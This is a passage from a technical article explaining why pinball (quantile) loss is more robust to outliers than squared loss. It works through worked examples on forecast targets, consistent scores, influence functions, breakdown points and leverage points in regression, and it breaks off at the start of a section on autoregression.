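# Pinball loss versus squared loss for forecasts: why quantile scoring is more robust to outliers

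## The two losses and the forecasts that minimise them

Squared loss and pinball loss both score a numerical forecast once the outcome is known. Squared loss is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Pinball loss is that distance multiplied by one weight if the outcome is above the forecast and another if it is below. Forecasters use both losses to fit a model to past data, by choosing the version of the model with the smallest loss, and to rank finished forecasts. Statisticians commonly call pinball loss the more robust of the two, meaning it is less affected by a few extreme observations.

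In the 18th century, Roger Boscovich and later Pierre-Simon Laplace fitted lines to data by minimising the sum of absolute errors. Boscovich did so decades before anyone published the method of least squares. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces the version with unequal weights back at least to Francis Edgeworth in 1888. Squared error nevertheless became more common, in good part because its algebra is convenient. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, examined 63 papers from the 2008 *Monthly Weather Review* that reported an average forecast score. Of these, 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss with equal weights. Absolute error was more common in business, where 36% of respondents to a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites used it and 9% used squared error.

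### Forecasts, scores and outliers

In what follows, a forecast is a single number q issued before the outcome y is known. A loss assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, and the penalty is zero for a perfect forecast. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 12 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and then sells 14 and 17. The squared losses are 4 and 9. The average score is the mean of these losses, 6.5, and lower is better.

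Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can at best assign probabilities to its possible values. A forecast's expected loss is its average loss under those probabilities, and the best forecast has the smallest expected loss. Depending on the loss, the best forecast may be the mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, or a quantile. The quantile of level τ (tau, a number between 0 and 1) is the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. If the 0.9-quantile of Monday's sales is 18, sales stay below 18 on about nine such Mondays in ten. The median is the quantile of level 0.5.

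An outlier is an observation far from the bulk of the data. How far is a matter of judgement, according to *What are outliers in the data?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute. One common convention flags any value that lies below the 0.25-quantile or above the 0.75-quantile by more than one and a half times the gap between them. In the handbook's example of 90 measurements, those quantiles are 429.75 and 742.25, so the upper limit is 1,211, and only the largest value, 1,441, lies beyond it. The convention does not distinguish a recording error from a real event. NIST advises finding out which it is before deleting anything, since outliers are often bad data but also often carry valuable information.

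### The formulas

For a forecast q and an outcome y:

squared loss = (y − q)²

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

The user picks τ in advance, and the two weights add up to 1. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), which applies pinball loss to tree heights measured by remote sensing, gives the example of τ = 0.2. A forecast one metre too low then has a loss of 0.2, and a forecast one metre too high has a loss of 0.8. Because forecasting too high is penalised four times as heavily, the best forecast is on the low side.

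Plotted against the error, pinball loss is a V, symmetric at τ = 0.5 and tilted otherwise. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names for it: quantile loss, lin-lin loss (because it is linear on both sides), and check loss or tick loss (because the tilted V resembles a tick mark). People who verify weather forecasts may know it as the quantile score, the name used in *Quantile Loss (Quantile Score)*, from the documentation of the Python verification package scores.

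| Position of the outcome | Squared loss | Pinball loss, τ = 0.5 | Pinball loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above the forecast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 above | 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 above | 10,000 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 below the forecast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 below | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 below | 10,000 | 50 | 10 |

Squared loss is measured in squared units (squared metres, squared dollars) and pinball loss in the units of the outcome, so only their growth down each column can be compared, not their levels. When the error grows from 10 to 100, squared loss grows a hundredfold and pinball loss tenfold. At τ = 0.9, an outcome above the forecast always gives nine times the loss of an outcome equally far below it.

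### Why one loss leads to the mean and the other to a quantile

Start with pinball loss and raise the forecast q by a tiny amount h. Every outcome at or below q is now farther away by h, which adds (1 − τ)h to its loss. Every outcome above q is now nearer by h, which saves τh. (A few outcomes may lie between the old forecast and the new one, but their share vanishes as h shrinks.) Write F(q) for the probability of an outcome at or below q. The expected loss then changes by

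(1 − τ)h × F(q) − τh × (1 − F(q)) = (F(q) − τ)h

so the slope of the expected loss at q is F(q) − τ. While fewer than a share τ of the outcomes lie at or below the forecast, the slope is negative and raising the forecast helps. Once more than a share τ lie there, raising it further hurts. The expected loss is smallest where F(q) = τ, and that point is the τ-quantile. Koenker reaches the same condition by calculus. Sometimes a whole range of values satisfies it: for the four outcomes 10, 11, 12 and 13 with τ = 0.5, any forecast from 11 to 12 does equally well, and by convention statisticians take the smallest.

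For squared loss, the same small step changes the loss at an outcome y by −2h(y − q), plus a term in h² that is negligible when h is tiny. Averaging over all outcomes gives a slope of 2 × (q − mean), which is negative when the forecast is below the mean, zero at the mean and positive above it. According to Gneiting, squared loss singles out the mean when the average squared outcome is finite, and pinball loss singles out the quantile when the mean is finite.

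The slope for squared loss depends on each outcome's signed distance from the forecast, q − y, and at the best forecast the distances above and below cancel. The slope for pinball loss depends only on whether each outcome is at or below the forecast, so only the number of outcomes on each side matters.

The counting rule also holds, almost exactly, for forecasts that depend on other variables. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, replaced the single number q with a linear formula in the predictors and chose its coefficients to minimise the total pinball loss, a method now called quantile regression. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, illustrate it with the pay of chief executives, household spending on food and the birthweight of infants. Koenker shows that if the formula includes a constant and has p coefficients, and at most p of the n observations lie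 exactly on the fitted line, then the number of observations strictly below the line is between τn − p and τn. With 100 observations, two coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 88 and 90 observations are below the line.

### Five numbers and one outlier

If the outcomes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 each have probability one fifth, their mean and median are both 12. For a forecast between 11 and 12, two fifths of the outcomes lie at or below it, so the slope of the expected pinball loss with τ = 0.5 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Between 12 and 13, the slope is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. The expected loss therefore falls until 12 and rises after it, so 12 is the best single forecast.

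Changing the outcome 14 to 114 raises the mean to 32, far from all five outcomes. The total distances above and below the mean must be equal, and here 114 lies 82 above it, while the other four outcomes lie 22, 21, 20 and 19 below, which also adds up to 82. The median stays at 12. The slopes on either side of 12 are still −0.1 and +0.1 because 114 is above 12, as 14 was, and they would be the same if the new value were a million.

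This protection depends on the outlier staying on the same side of the median as the value it replaces. Koenker attaches this condition to the claim that one can move probability around without changing the median. If −1,000 replaces 14 instead, an outcome crosses the median, which moves to 11, the next value down, while the mean falls to −190.8. Not every quantile is as robust as the median. With τ = 0.9 and only five outcomes, the forecast that minimises pinball loss is the largest outcome, because fewer than nine tenths of the outcomes lie at or below any smaller value. That forecast is 14 in the original data and 114 after the replacement, so pinball loss gives no protection in this case.

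### The usual explanation

Most accounts attribute the robustness of pinball loss to how fast the two losses grow with the size of the error. Chi and colleagues write that squared loss gives disproportionate weight to large errors, whereas pinball loss rises only linearly and so gives extreme values less weight. They use the median and the mean as the familiar example. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly says that outliers and heavy tails inflate the squared penalty, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends median regression as less sensitive to large errors because the absolute error grows linearly.

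In their own work, Chi and colleagues forecast the monthly change in US unemployment one month ahead from 130 economic and financial series, re-estimating their models as each new month of data came in. After the outbreak of COVID-19, forecasts from models trained with pinball loss stayed stable and plausible, while those from models trained with squared loss became erratic. This is useful evidence of how extreme months in the data affect a fitted model, though it covers one episode and consists of a chart of the forecasts.

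Linear growth is a good rule of thumb for explaining pinball loss's robustness, but it is not quite the reason. Gneiting sets out all the reasonably smooth losses for which a given quantile is the best forecast, and many of them grow much faster than linearly. One example is to cube the forecast and the outcome before applying pinball loss. At τ = 0.5, a forecast of 12 and an outcome of 114 then produce a loss of 739,908, against 10,404 for squared loss. The best forecast for the five numbers is still 12, because cubing leaves their order unchanged. Gneiting also gives a family of losses that lead to the mean, with growth set by an exponent. With an exponent of 1.1, the loss grows barely faster than linearly, but the best forecast for the altered data is still 32. The median stays in place because it depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of the forecast, not on how far away they are.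 For losses that depend only on the error y − q, growing linearly on each side is the same as having a constant slope there, so the rule of thumb is usually harmless.

The claim of robustness can do harm when people extend it from fitted forecasts to scores. A fitted forecast's robustness depends on the slope of the loss, which is the pull that one outcome exerts on the forecast. Statisticians measure this pull exactly with influence functions and breakdown points. The robustness of a ranking needs a separate check, because the ranking depends on the difference between two forecasts' losses on the same extreme outcome, and the slope at the best forecast is not enough to determine that difference. The average score can rise sharply even when the best forecast stays the same. In the five-number example, the forecast of 12 is best under pinball loss at τ = 0.5 both before and after the replacement,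 but its average score rises from 0.6 to 10.6, and all of that increase comes from one outcome.

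## Choosing whether to forecast a mean or a quantile

Minimizing squared loss gives the mean and minimizing pinball loss gives a quantile, so a forecaster who switches to pinball loss for robustness also changes what they are forecasting. This does no harm when τ = 0.5 and the distribution is symmetric, because the mean and median are equal. But many quantities, such as sales of slow-moving products and the cost of insurance claims, are skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. Their mean can be far above their median, so the forecaster needs to know which of the two is useful before asking which is less sensitive to outliers.

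### A product that sells on four days in ten

Suppose a shop sells none of a certain product on six days in ten, and ten units on each of the other four. Mean daily sales are 4 and the median is 0. The table gives the expected loss from forecasting either number every day. (Absolute error ranks forecasts in the same order as pinball loss at τ = 0.5.)

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
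|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| 4 (the mean) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24 |

The forecast of 0 has the lower absolute error, and the forecast of 4 has the lower squared error. Both losses are working correctly. The forecast of 0 is exactly right on most days, while the forecast of 4 is wrong every day but adds up to the right total over a long period.

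If the shop sold 1,000 units on each busy day instead of ten, the mean would rise to 400 and the median would still be 0. This stability is useful when a large value is a typing error. But here the large values are all of the shop's sales of the product, so the median doesn't show how much the shop sells.

Forecasters call this pattern of many periods without sales intermittent demand. According to *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022), a flat forecast of zero often has the lowest mean absolute error for such series, because zero is the median. *A two stage statistical framework for cold start spare part demand forecasting* recommends mean absolute error because it is robust to occasional large deviations. But for parts that nobody orders in most periods, that measure can favour a forecast of no demand. The paper also reports root mean squared error, on the grounds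 that occasional bursts of high demand matter.

Others have chosen measures that target the mean. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) proposes several for spare parts. The M5 forecasting competition of 2020 covered 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, many with frequent zeros, and its organisers scored entries with a scaled form of squared error. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe this measure as approximating the mean of each series.

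### Consistent scores

A score is consistent for a target, such as the mean or the 0.9-quantile, if a forecaster can do no better on average than to report that target. To put this exactly, write T(F) for the value of the target when the outcome Y has the probability distribution F. The score S is consistent for T if

expected value of S(T(F), Y) ≤ expected value of S(q, Y)

for every forecast q and every distribution F under consideration. It is strictly consistent if every forecast other than T(F) does worse. The stricter version excludes useless cases, such as a score of 0 for every forecast, which satisfies the inequality for any target whatever.

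Murphy and Daan introduced the term "consistent" in 1985, and Gneiting stresses that it has meaning only for a fixed target. Squared loss is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median but not the mean, and pinball loss for the quantile at its own level τ.

Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, compare strict consistency to a truth serum. Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, note that a consistent score rewards honest reporting. It does so on average, so an honest forecast can still lose to a dishonest one on any given day. Fissler and colleagues also describe how the incentive fails in a contest where only the winner gets a prize. Entrants then want the best chance of finishing first rather than the lowest expected score, and may improve that chance by reporting something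 other than the true mean or quantile.

A consistent score is also of little use if forecasters do not know its target. Gneiting repeats a warning from the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams that surveys usually ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some respondents may then give a mean, others a median or the most likely value (the mode), and others a quantile that reflects the consequences they face for being wrong.

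There is evidence that forecasters differ in whether they report a mean, a median or a mode. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) develops tests of whether forecasts make good use of the available information when nobody knows which of the three the forecaster had in mind. Forecasts of US economic output in the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare, fitted best as means or something close to them. Individuals' forecasts of their own income fitted best as modes. An analyst who scored the income forecasts with squared loss or pinball loss would therefore be judging them as means or quantiles, although they fitted best as modes. When a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the tests cannot identify which measure the forecaster meant, because the mean, median and mode coincide, but in that case it makes no difference.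 Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) addressed the related problem of estimating from past forecasts and outcomes which quantile a forecaster had been reporting.

It is simpler to choose the target beforehand. Gneiting gives two ways to do this. The organiser can announce the loss and let forecasters work out the best forecast for it, or ask for a named target and score it with a loss that is consistent for that target. If a competition uses several losses with different targets, entrants should be free to submit a different forecast for each loss.

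### A simulation in which the better-informed forecaster loses

Gneiting shows what can go wrong otherwise with a simulation of a highly volatile asset. Its value on day t is Y = Z², where Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The variance changes from day to day according to

today's σ² = 0.20 × yesterday's Z² + 0.75 × yesterday's σ² + 0.05

so a large value on one day makes large values more likely on the next. In the long run σ² averages 1.

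Three imaginary forecasters predict the next day's value on 100,000 successive days. The statistician knows how the data are generated and what σ² is, and forecasts the mean, which equals σ². The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows and also knows in advance which loss function will be used. He forecasts the mean under squared error and the median, which is 0.455σ², under absolute error.

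| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | σ² | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Mr. Bayes | σ² or 0.455σ², depending on the loss | 5.07 | 0.86 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, despite knowing nothing about the asset and never changing the forecast, because the statistician's forecast is usually too high. On an average day, with σ² = 1, the statistician forecasts 1, but the value has about a 68% chance of falling below that. The median is 0.455, which is slightly closer to the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 than to the statistician's. The expected absolute errors on such a day are 0.962 for the pessimist, 0.968 for the statistician and 0.857 for someone who forecasts the median.

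The statistician loses because he reports the mean, while absolute error rewards the median. Mr. Bayes has no better information, yet his score of 0.86 is well ahead of both. The result is therefore an argument against collecting forecasts of the mean and then ranking them by absolute error for its robustness. It is not an argument against absolute error or pinball loss, as long as the forecasters know that the median is the target.

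Absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome, gives stranger results. The pessimist's average error is about one eighteenth of the statistician's, and Mr. Bayes gets the lowest average by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day. In the 2007 business survey mentioned earlier, 44% of respondents used this measure, more than used absolute or squared error.

The squared errors in the table also need some caution. Gneiting's parameters imply a long-run expected squared error of about 11.1 for the statistician, more than twice the simulated 5.07, whereas the simulated absolute error of 0.97 agrees with theory. This is probably because rare spells of extreme volatility contribute much of the expected squared error, and even a sample of 100,000 days can contain too few of them for the average to be close to its expected value. The order of the forecasters does not change, since the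 long-run expected squared errors are about 16.6 for the pessimist and 31.7 for the optimist.

### Deriving the quantile level from costs

Sometimes the costs of being wrong determine the target. Suppose the shop puts q units on the shelf each morning and throws away whatever is left in the evening. If customers want y units, the day's cost is

shortage cost per unit × (y − q) if y is at or above q, and surplus cost per unit × (q − y) if y is below q

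The shortage cost is the profit the shop loses when a customer finds the shelf empty, and the surplus cost is its loss on a unit it throws away. Dividing the whole expression by the sum of the two unit costs does not affect which q is cheapest, and it turns the two weights into fractions that add up to 1. The result is pinball loss with

τ = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

so the cheapest stock is the τ-quantile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy for the day. Edgeworth studied a version of it in 1888, asking how much cash a bank should hold against unpredictable withdrawals.

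Suppose the shop from the first example buys the product for 1 and sells it for 4. A missing unit costs it 3 and a leftover unit costs it 1, so τ = 0.75. Demand is zero on only 60% of days, so the 0.75-quantile is 10. Stocking ten units costs the shop 0.6 × 10 × 1 = 6 a day on average. Stocking none costs 0.4 × 10 × 3 = 12. Stocking the mean of 4 costs 0.6 × 4 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 × 3 = 9.6, 60% more than stocking ten. If a shortage cost less than one and a half times as much as a surplus, τ would be below 0.6 and the shop would do best to stock nothing. Stocking 4 is not better than both 0 and 10 at any ratio of costs.

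The formula assumes that each missing or leftover unit costs the same as the last and that stock does not carry over to the next day. Gneiting (2011) partly relaxes the first assumption by describing a wider class of economically relevant losses for which the best forecast is still a quantile, with a level that again depends on the separate costs of forecasting too low and too high. For example, a wind turbine's power rises much faster than the wind speed, but if the cost of a forecast error is proportional to the resulting error in power, the best forecast of the wind speed is still a quantile.

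Fissler and colleagues also use the example of a windmill owner who sells electricity in advance and pays known penalties for delivering too much or too little. They advise ranking forecasts by that actual cost if it is known, and by a general-purpose consistent score otherwise.

A promise to customers can also set the quantile level. In an example from *Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, a network provider promises that on at least 99% of days no interruption will last longer than a minute, so it needs to forecast the 0.99-quantile of each day's longest interruption. The documentation recommends using pinball loss at that level both to fit the model and to compare it with others.

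As in the five-number example, a quantile this high lacks the median's robustness, because only three or four days a year fall above it. A shop has the same problem if shortages are very expensive, since that pushes τ towards 1. Lowering τ would make the forecast steadier, but the forecast would then suit different costs from the ones the user faces.

### Totals, budgets and prices

Some uses require a mean. An annual budget has to cover the sum of many uncertain expenses, and the mean of that sum equals the sum of the means, whether or not the expenses are related. Medians and other quantiles do not generally add up this way.

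Over ten days, the shop's daily medians add up to 0, but if sales on different days are independent, the median of the ten-day total is 40, the same as its mean. The daily 0.75-quantiles add up to 100, while the 0.75-quantile of the total is only 50. The figure of 100 suits a shop that must throw away unsold stock every evening, since it needs ten units each morning. A shop that can keep its stock for all ten days needs only 50, because quiet days offset busy ones.

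*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes the same point with two series that have the same skewed distribution, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The medians add up to 3.356. The median of the total is 3.672 if the series are unrelated, about 3.42 if they tend to rise and fall together, and about 3.83 if one tends to rise when the other falls. The mean of the total is 4 in all three cases. The gap between the sum and the total's quantile is wider for high quantiles. When the series are unrelated, their 0.95-quantiles add up to about 9.49, while the 0.95-quantile of the total is about 7.75.

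This matters to retailers, who often want forecasts for single products to add up to the forecasts for stores and regions. The paper concludes that squared error, or an equivalent measure, is the only sensible way to score forecasts that must add up, and it disputes a recommendation by Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes to use scaled absolute error. It allows an exception for symmetric distributions, but daily sales of one product in one store are rarely symmetric. The argument also does not apply when each forecast serves a separate stocking decision, because the quantiles then don't need to add up.

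In insurance pricing, a quantile can't replace the mean, because the premiums together have to pay for the claims. Fissler and colleagues work with 82,017 claims by injured workers, whose costs are so skewed that the mean is far above the median. They forecast the mean because it informs adequate prices and because the average of the individual forecasts then estimates the average claim cost across the portfolio.

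One of their models misses that target. It fits the logarithm of the cost by least squares and then converts the result back into money. Taking logarithms is a common way to reduce the influence of large values, but if the logarithms are symmetric, converting their mean back gives the median cost. The forecasts were much too low on average for both women and men. Fissler and colleagues scored them with the Gamma deviance, a loss that is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean but depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. On new data the model scored 11.8, far worse than the 5.04 they got by forecasting the same average cost for every claim. Multiplying its forecasts by a constant to remove the average shortfall lowered the score to 3.83.

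A forecaster who needs a mean does not have to use squared loss. Other losses, such as the Gamma deviance, also target the mean but give less weight to large values, so the forecaster can look for a less sensitive score among them.

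## Fitting a forecast to data that contain extreme values

After choosing a target, the forecaster must estimate it from past data, some of which may be extreme. In the five-number example, one outlier moved the mean far from the rest of the data and the 0.9-quantile from 14 to 114, but left the median unchanged. Statisticians describe such effects with two measures. The influence function shows how adding a very small share of data at one chosen value changes an estimate. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far.

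### The influence of one extreme value

Suppose past outcomes have a distribution F with mean μ (mu). Now mix in a small share ε (epsilon) of new data, all with the same value y. The mean becomes

(1 − ε) × μ + ε × y = μ + ε × (y − μ)

Dividing the change in the mean by ε gives the mean's influence function, y − μ, which grows without bound as y moves away from μ. If 1% of the data lie 1,000 above the old mean, the new mean is 10 higher, and if they lie a million above it, the new mean is 10,000 higher.

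For a quantile, start from the condition F(q) = τ. In the mixture, the original data at or below q make up a share (1 − ε) × F(q) of the total. If y is above q, the new data add nothing to this share, so the new quantile satisfies

(1 − ε) × F(q) = τ

F(q) therefore has to rise from τ to τ/(1 − ε), which is about τ + ετ when ε is small. The density f(q) is the rate at which F rises at q, so q has to rise by about ετ/f(q). If y is below q, the same steps give a fall of about ε(1 − τ)/f(q). The influence function of the quantile is

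τ/f(q) if y is above q, and −(1 − τ)/f(q) if y is below q

Textbooks often combine the two cases as (τ − 1[y below q])/f(q), where 1[y below q] equals 1 if y is below q and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the distance between y and q, so a value of a million has the same influence as a value just above the quantile. Koenker calls quantiles "inherently local" for this reason.

The influence is limited but can still be large. The table gives the influence of an added value on several quantiles of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

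| Quantile level τ | Influence of a value above the quantile | Influence of a value below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.36 | −0.79 |
| 0.9 | 5.13 | −0.57 |
| 0.95 | 9.21 | −0.48 |
| 0.99 | 37.1 | −0.38 |

A value five standard deviations above the mean has an influence of 5 on the mean and 9.21 on the 0.95-quantile, so adding a few such values moves the 0.95-quantile almost twice as far as the mean. The mean is more sensitive than the 0.95-quantile only when the added values are more than 9.21 standard deviations above the mean. It is more sensitive than the median when they are more than 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

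High quantiles are sensitive because few observations lie near them. The density of a normal distribution at its 0.95-quantile is about a quarter of the density at the median, so the quantile must move about four times as far to pass the same share of the data. The numerator, τ, is also almost twice as large as at the median.

The last column shows that this weakness is one-sided. Values below the 0.95-quantile influence that quantile less than they influence the median. A faulty sensor that sometimes records zeros therefore does little harm to forecasts of high quantiles, whereas one that records spikes does serious harm. The reverse is true for low quantiles.

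Even the median can be fragile if few observations lie near it. Suppose a sample has 51 values close to 0 and 50 close to 10. The median is the 51st value in order, which is close to 0. If two values above 10 are added, the median becomes the 52nd of 103 values, which is close to 10. The new values need not be outliers, since values of 11 would have the same effect as values of a million.

### How much bad data an estimate can withstand

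The influence function describes the effect of very small shares of bad data. For larger shares, one can solve the equation for the new quantile exactly. In the table below, the original data again have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all the bad values equal 100.

| Share of bad values | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile | 0.95-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
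| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.75 |
| 4% | 4 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 2.31 |
| 6% | 6 | 0.08 | 1.72 | 100 |

With 4% bad values, the influence function predicts that the 0.95-quantile will rise by about 0.37. It actually rises by 0.67, because the density falls as the quantile moves outwards. With 6% bad values, the good data make up 94% of the total, so the 0.95-quantile must be one of the bad values.

Bad values at the top can move the τ-quantile arbitrarily far once their share of the data reaches 1 − τ, and bad values at the bottom can do so once their share reaches τ. The quantile's breakdown point is the smaller of these two shares, min(τ, 1 − τ), which is 50% for the median, 10% for the 0.9-quantile and 1% for the 0.99-quantile. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because any share of bad data, however small, can move it arbitrarily far if the values are extreme enough.

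*Quantile Regression and Distributional Methods*, an online textbook chapter, gives an example with 99 observations. The first 98 are the numbers from 1 to 98, and the last can grow without limit. The mean grows with it, but the median stays at 50. Pushing the median arbitrarily high would take 50 extreme values, compared with 10 for the 0.9-quantile and 5 for the 0.95-quantile. The 0.99-quantile is the largest observation, so a single extreme value can push it arbitrarily high, just as it can the mean.

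These figures are based on treating large values as contamination. If 6% of days really have a value of 100, the correct 0.95-quantile is 100, and an estimate near 1.64 would be wrong. The breakdown point measures how well an estimate withstands errors in the data, but a user who wants to forecast extremes may want real extremes to affect the estimate.

### The cost in precision

An estimate from a finite sample varies from one sample to the next, and the median often varies more than the mean when the data contain no outliers. The influence function gives the size of this variation. In a large sample of n independent observations, the variance of an estimate is roughly the average squared influence divided by n. For the mean, the average squared influence is the variance of the data, σ². For a quantile, a share τ of the data has influence −(1 − τ)/f(q) and a share 1 − τ has influence τ/f(q),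 so the average square is

τ × (1 − τ)²/f(q)² + (1 − τ) × τ²/f(q)² = τ(1 − τ)/f(q)²

At the median this equals 1/(4f(q)²). The efficiency of the median relative to the mean is the mean's variance divided by the median's, or 4f(q)²σ². The mean is more precise when this ratio is below 1.

| Distribution | Variance | Density at the median | Efficiency of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.64 |
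| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | 0.368 | 1.62 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The value for normal data is exactly 2/π. A median of 100 normal observations is about as precise as a mean of 64, so a forecaster who uses the median unnecessarily in effect discards more than a third of the data. The other two distributions produce extreme values more often. The Student t distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, and the Laplace distribution has a sharp peak in the middle. For both, the median makes better use of the data.

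The mean does well on normal data because squared loss suits such data exactly. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* shows that if the errors are normal with constant variance, minimising squared loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Minimising absolute error is likewise the same as maximum likelihood if the errors follow a Laplace distribution with constant scale, whose log-density falls in proportion to the distance from the centre.

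A small amount of contamination is enough to cancel the mean's advantage. If 10% of otherwise normal observations come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation, the mean and median are almost equally precise. If 1% come from one with ten times the standard deviation, the median's efficiency relative to the mean rises to 1.24. For Student t distributions, the mean is slightly more precise with 5 degrees of freedom (the median's relative efficiency is 0.96), and the median is more precise with 4 (1.125).

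With still heavier tails, the median is clearly more reliable than the mean. If the tail index, which describes how fast extreme values become rare, is below 2, the variance of the data is infinite and the usual formula for the precision of the mean no longer applies. The Cauchy distribution has a tail index of 1 and no mean. An average of 1,000 Cauchy observations varies as much as a single observation, while the median becomes more precise as the sample grows.

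Estimates of other quantiles are usually less precise than estimates of the median. *Quantile Regression and Distributional Methods* reports a simulation with 400 samples of 400 normal observations each. The standard deviation of the estimate across samples was 0.060 for the median and 0.102 for the 0.95-quantile. The theoretical value for the mean is 0.050.

Efficiency is only a reason to choose between the mean and median when both estimate the same quantity, as they do in symmetric distributions.

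Combining quantiles can also recover much of the lost precision. In the 1978 paper that introduced quantile regression, Bassett and Koenker used it to extend some well-known robust estimates of a distribution's centre to linear models. They proposed estimators that are comparable in efficiency to least squares when the errors are normal.

### Extreme values of the predictors

So far, each forecast has been a single number. Most forecasting models also use predictors, such as temperature or last week's sales, which can be extreme too. An observation with extreme predictor values is called a leverage point because it can tilt a fitted line, like a push on the end of a long lever.

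Five points lie on the line y = x, with x running from 1 to 5, and a model forecasts y as b × x. Both squared loss and pinball loss with τ = 0.5 give the slope b = 1. The table shows the slope each loss gives after we add a sixth point.

| Sixth point (x, y) | Least-squares slope | Median-regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1000) | 47.7 | 1 |
| (14, 0) | 0.22 | 1 |
| (16, 0) | 0.18 | 0 |
| (100, 0) | 0.005 | 0 |
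| (100, 100) | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the outcome is extreme and the predictor is ordinary. The least-squares slope is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x², or 3,055/64, so the outlier determines almost all of it. The outlier's size does not affect the median regression fit, as expected from the influence function.

The later rows show the limits of this protection. For positive x, the absolute error of a point can be written as

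|y − bx| = x × |y/x − b|

so the best slope is a weighted median of the ratios y/x, with each ratio weighted by x. The five original points all have a ratio of 1 and a total weight of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. A sixth point at (14, 0) has a ratio of 0 and a weight of 14, which is not enough to change the median. At (16, 0) its weight exceeds that of all the other points together, and the slope drops from 1 to 0. One bad observation in six has then taken complete control of the fit.

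Least squares also fails here, but more gradually. With the point at (14, 0), the least-squares slope has already fallen to 0.22 while the median-regression slope is still 1, so median regression has some resistance to moderate leverage points. With the point at (100, 0), both fits are useless. Adding a constant to the model does not solve the problem, because the median-regression line then runs through (3, 3) and (100, 0), with a slope of −0.03.

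Pinball loss limits the effect of extreme outcomes on the fit, but not the effect of extreme predictors. When the slope b changes slightly, the squared loss of an observation changes in proportion to its error times x. The pinball loss changes in proportion to x times either τ or −(1 − τ), depending on whether the outcome is above or below the line. The size of the error therefore has no effect on this change, but a large x still makes it large.

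A leverage point can improve a fit. The point at (100, 100) lies on the same line as the others and makes the slope easier to estimate, because a small change in the slope would cause a large error there. Deleting every observation with extreme predictors would throw away some of the most informative data.

Koenker's textbook *Quantile Regression* explains the weakness of least squares in another way. A least-squares line with an intercept is a weighted average of all the lines through pairs of data points, with weights proportional to the squared distance between the two x values. If five points are at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a sixth is at x = 100, the pairs that include the sixth point have 99.9% of the weight.

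General claims that median regression is robust often leave out leverage points, which are observations with extreme predictor values. Median regression is an M-estimator, part of a class that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. *Robust Regression*, an appendix on these methods, presents them for a linear model that is correct except that its errors may have heavy tails. The outliers in that setting are in the outcomes, and pinball loss helps with those. *Quantile Regression and Distributional Methods* says explicitly that the protection covers the outcome and not the predictors.

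Adrover, Maronna and Yohai (2004), in *Robust regression quantiles*, developed alternative estimates of regression quantiles that avoid this weakness and reach the highest breakdown point possible for the problem. But a high breakdown point does not guarantee a bounded influence function. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) derives the influence function for another class of robust regression methods and shows that it is bounded in the outcome but not in the predictors. Such a method can tolerate a large share of bad data and still react strongly to a small share with extreme predictor values.

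### When an outlier becomes a predictor

Many time series models forecast today's value from yesterday's, an approach called autoregression. In these models, a spike is an extreme outcome on the day it occurs and an extreme predictor the day after.

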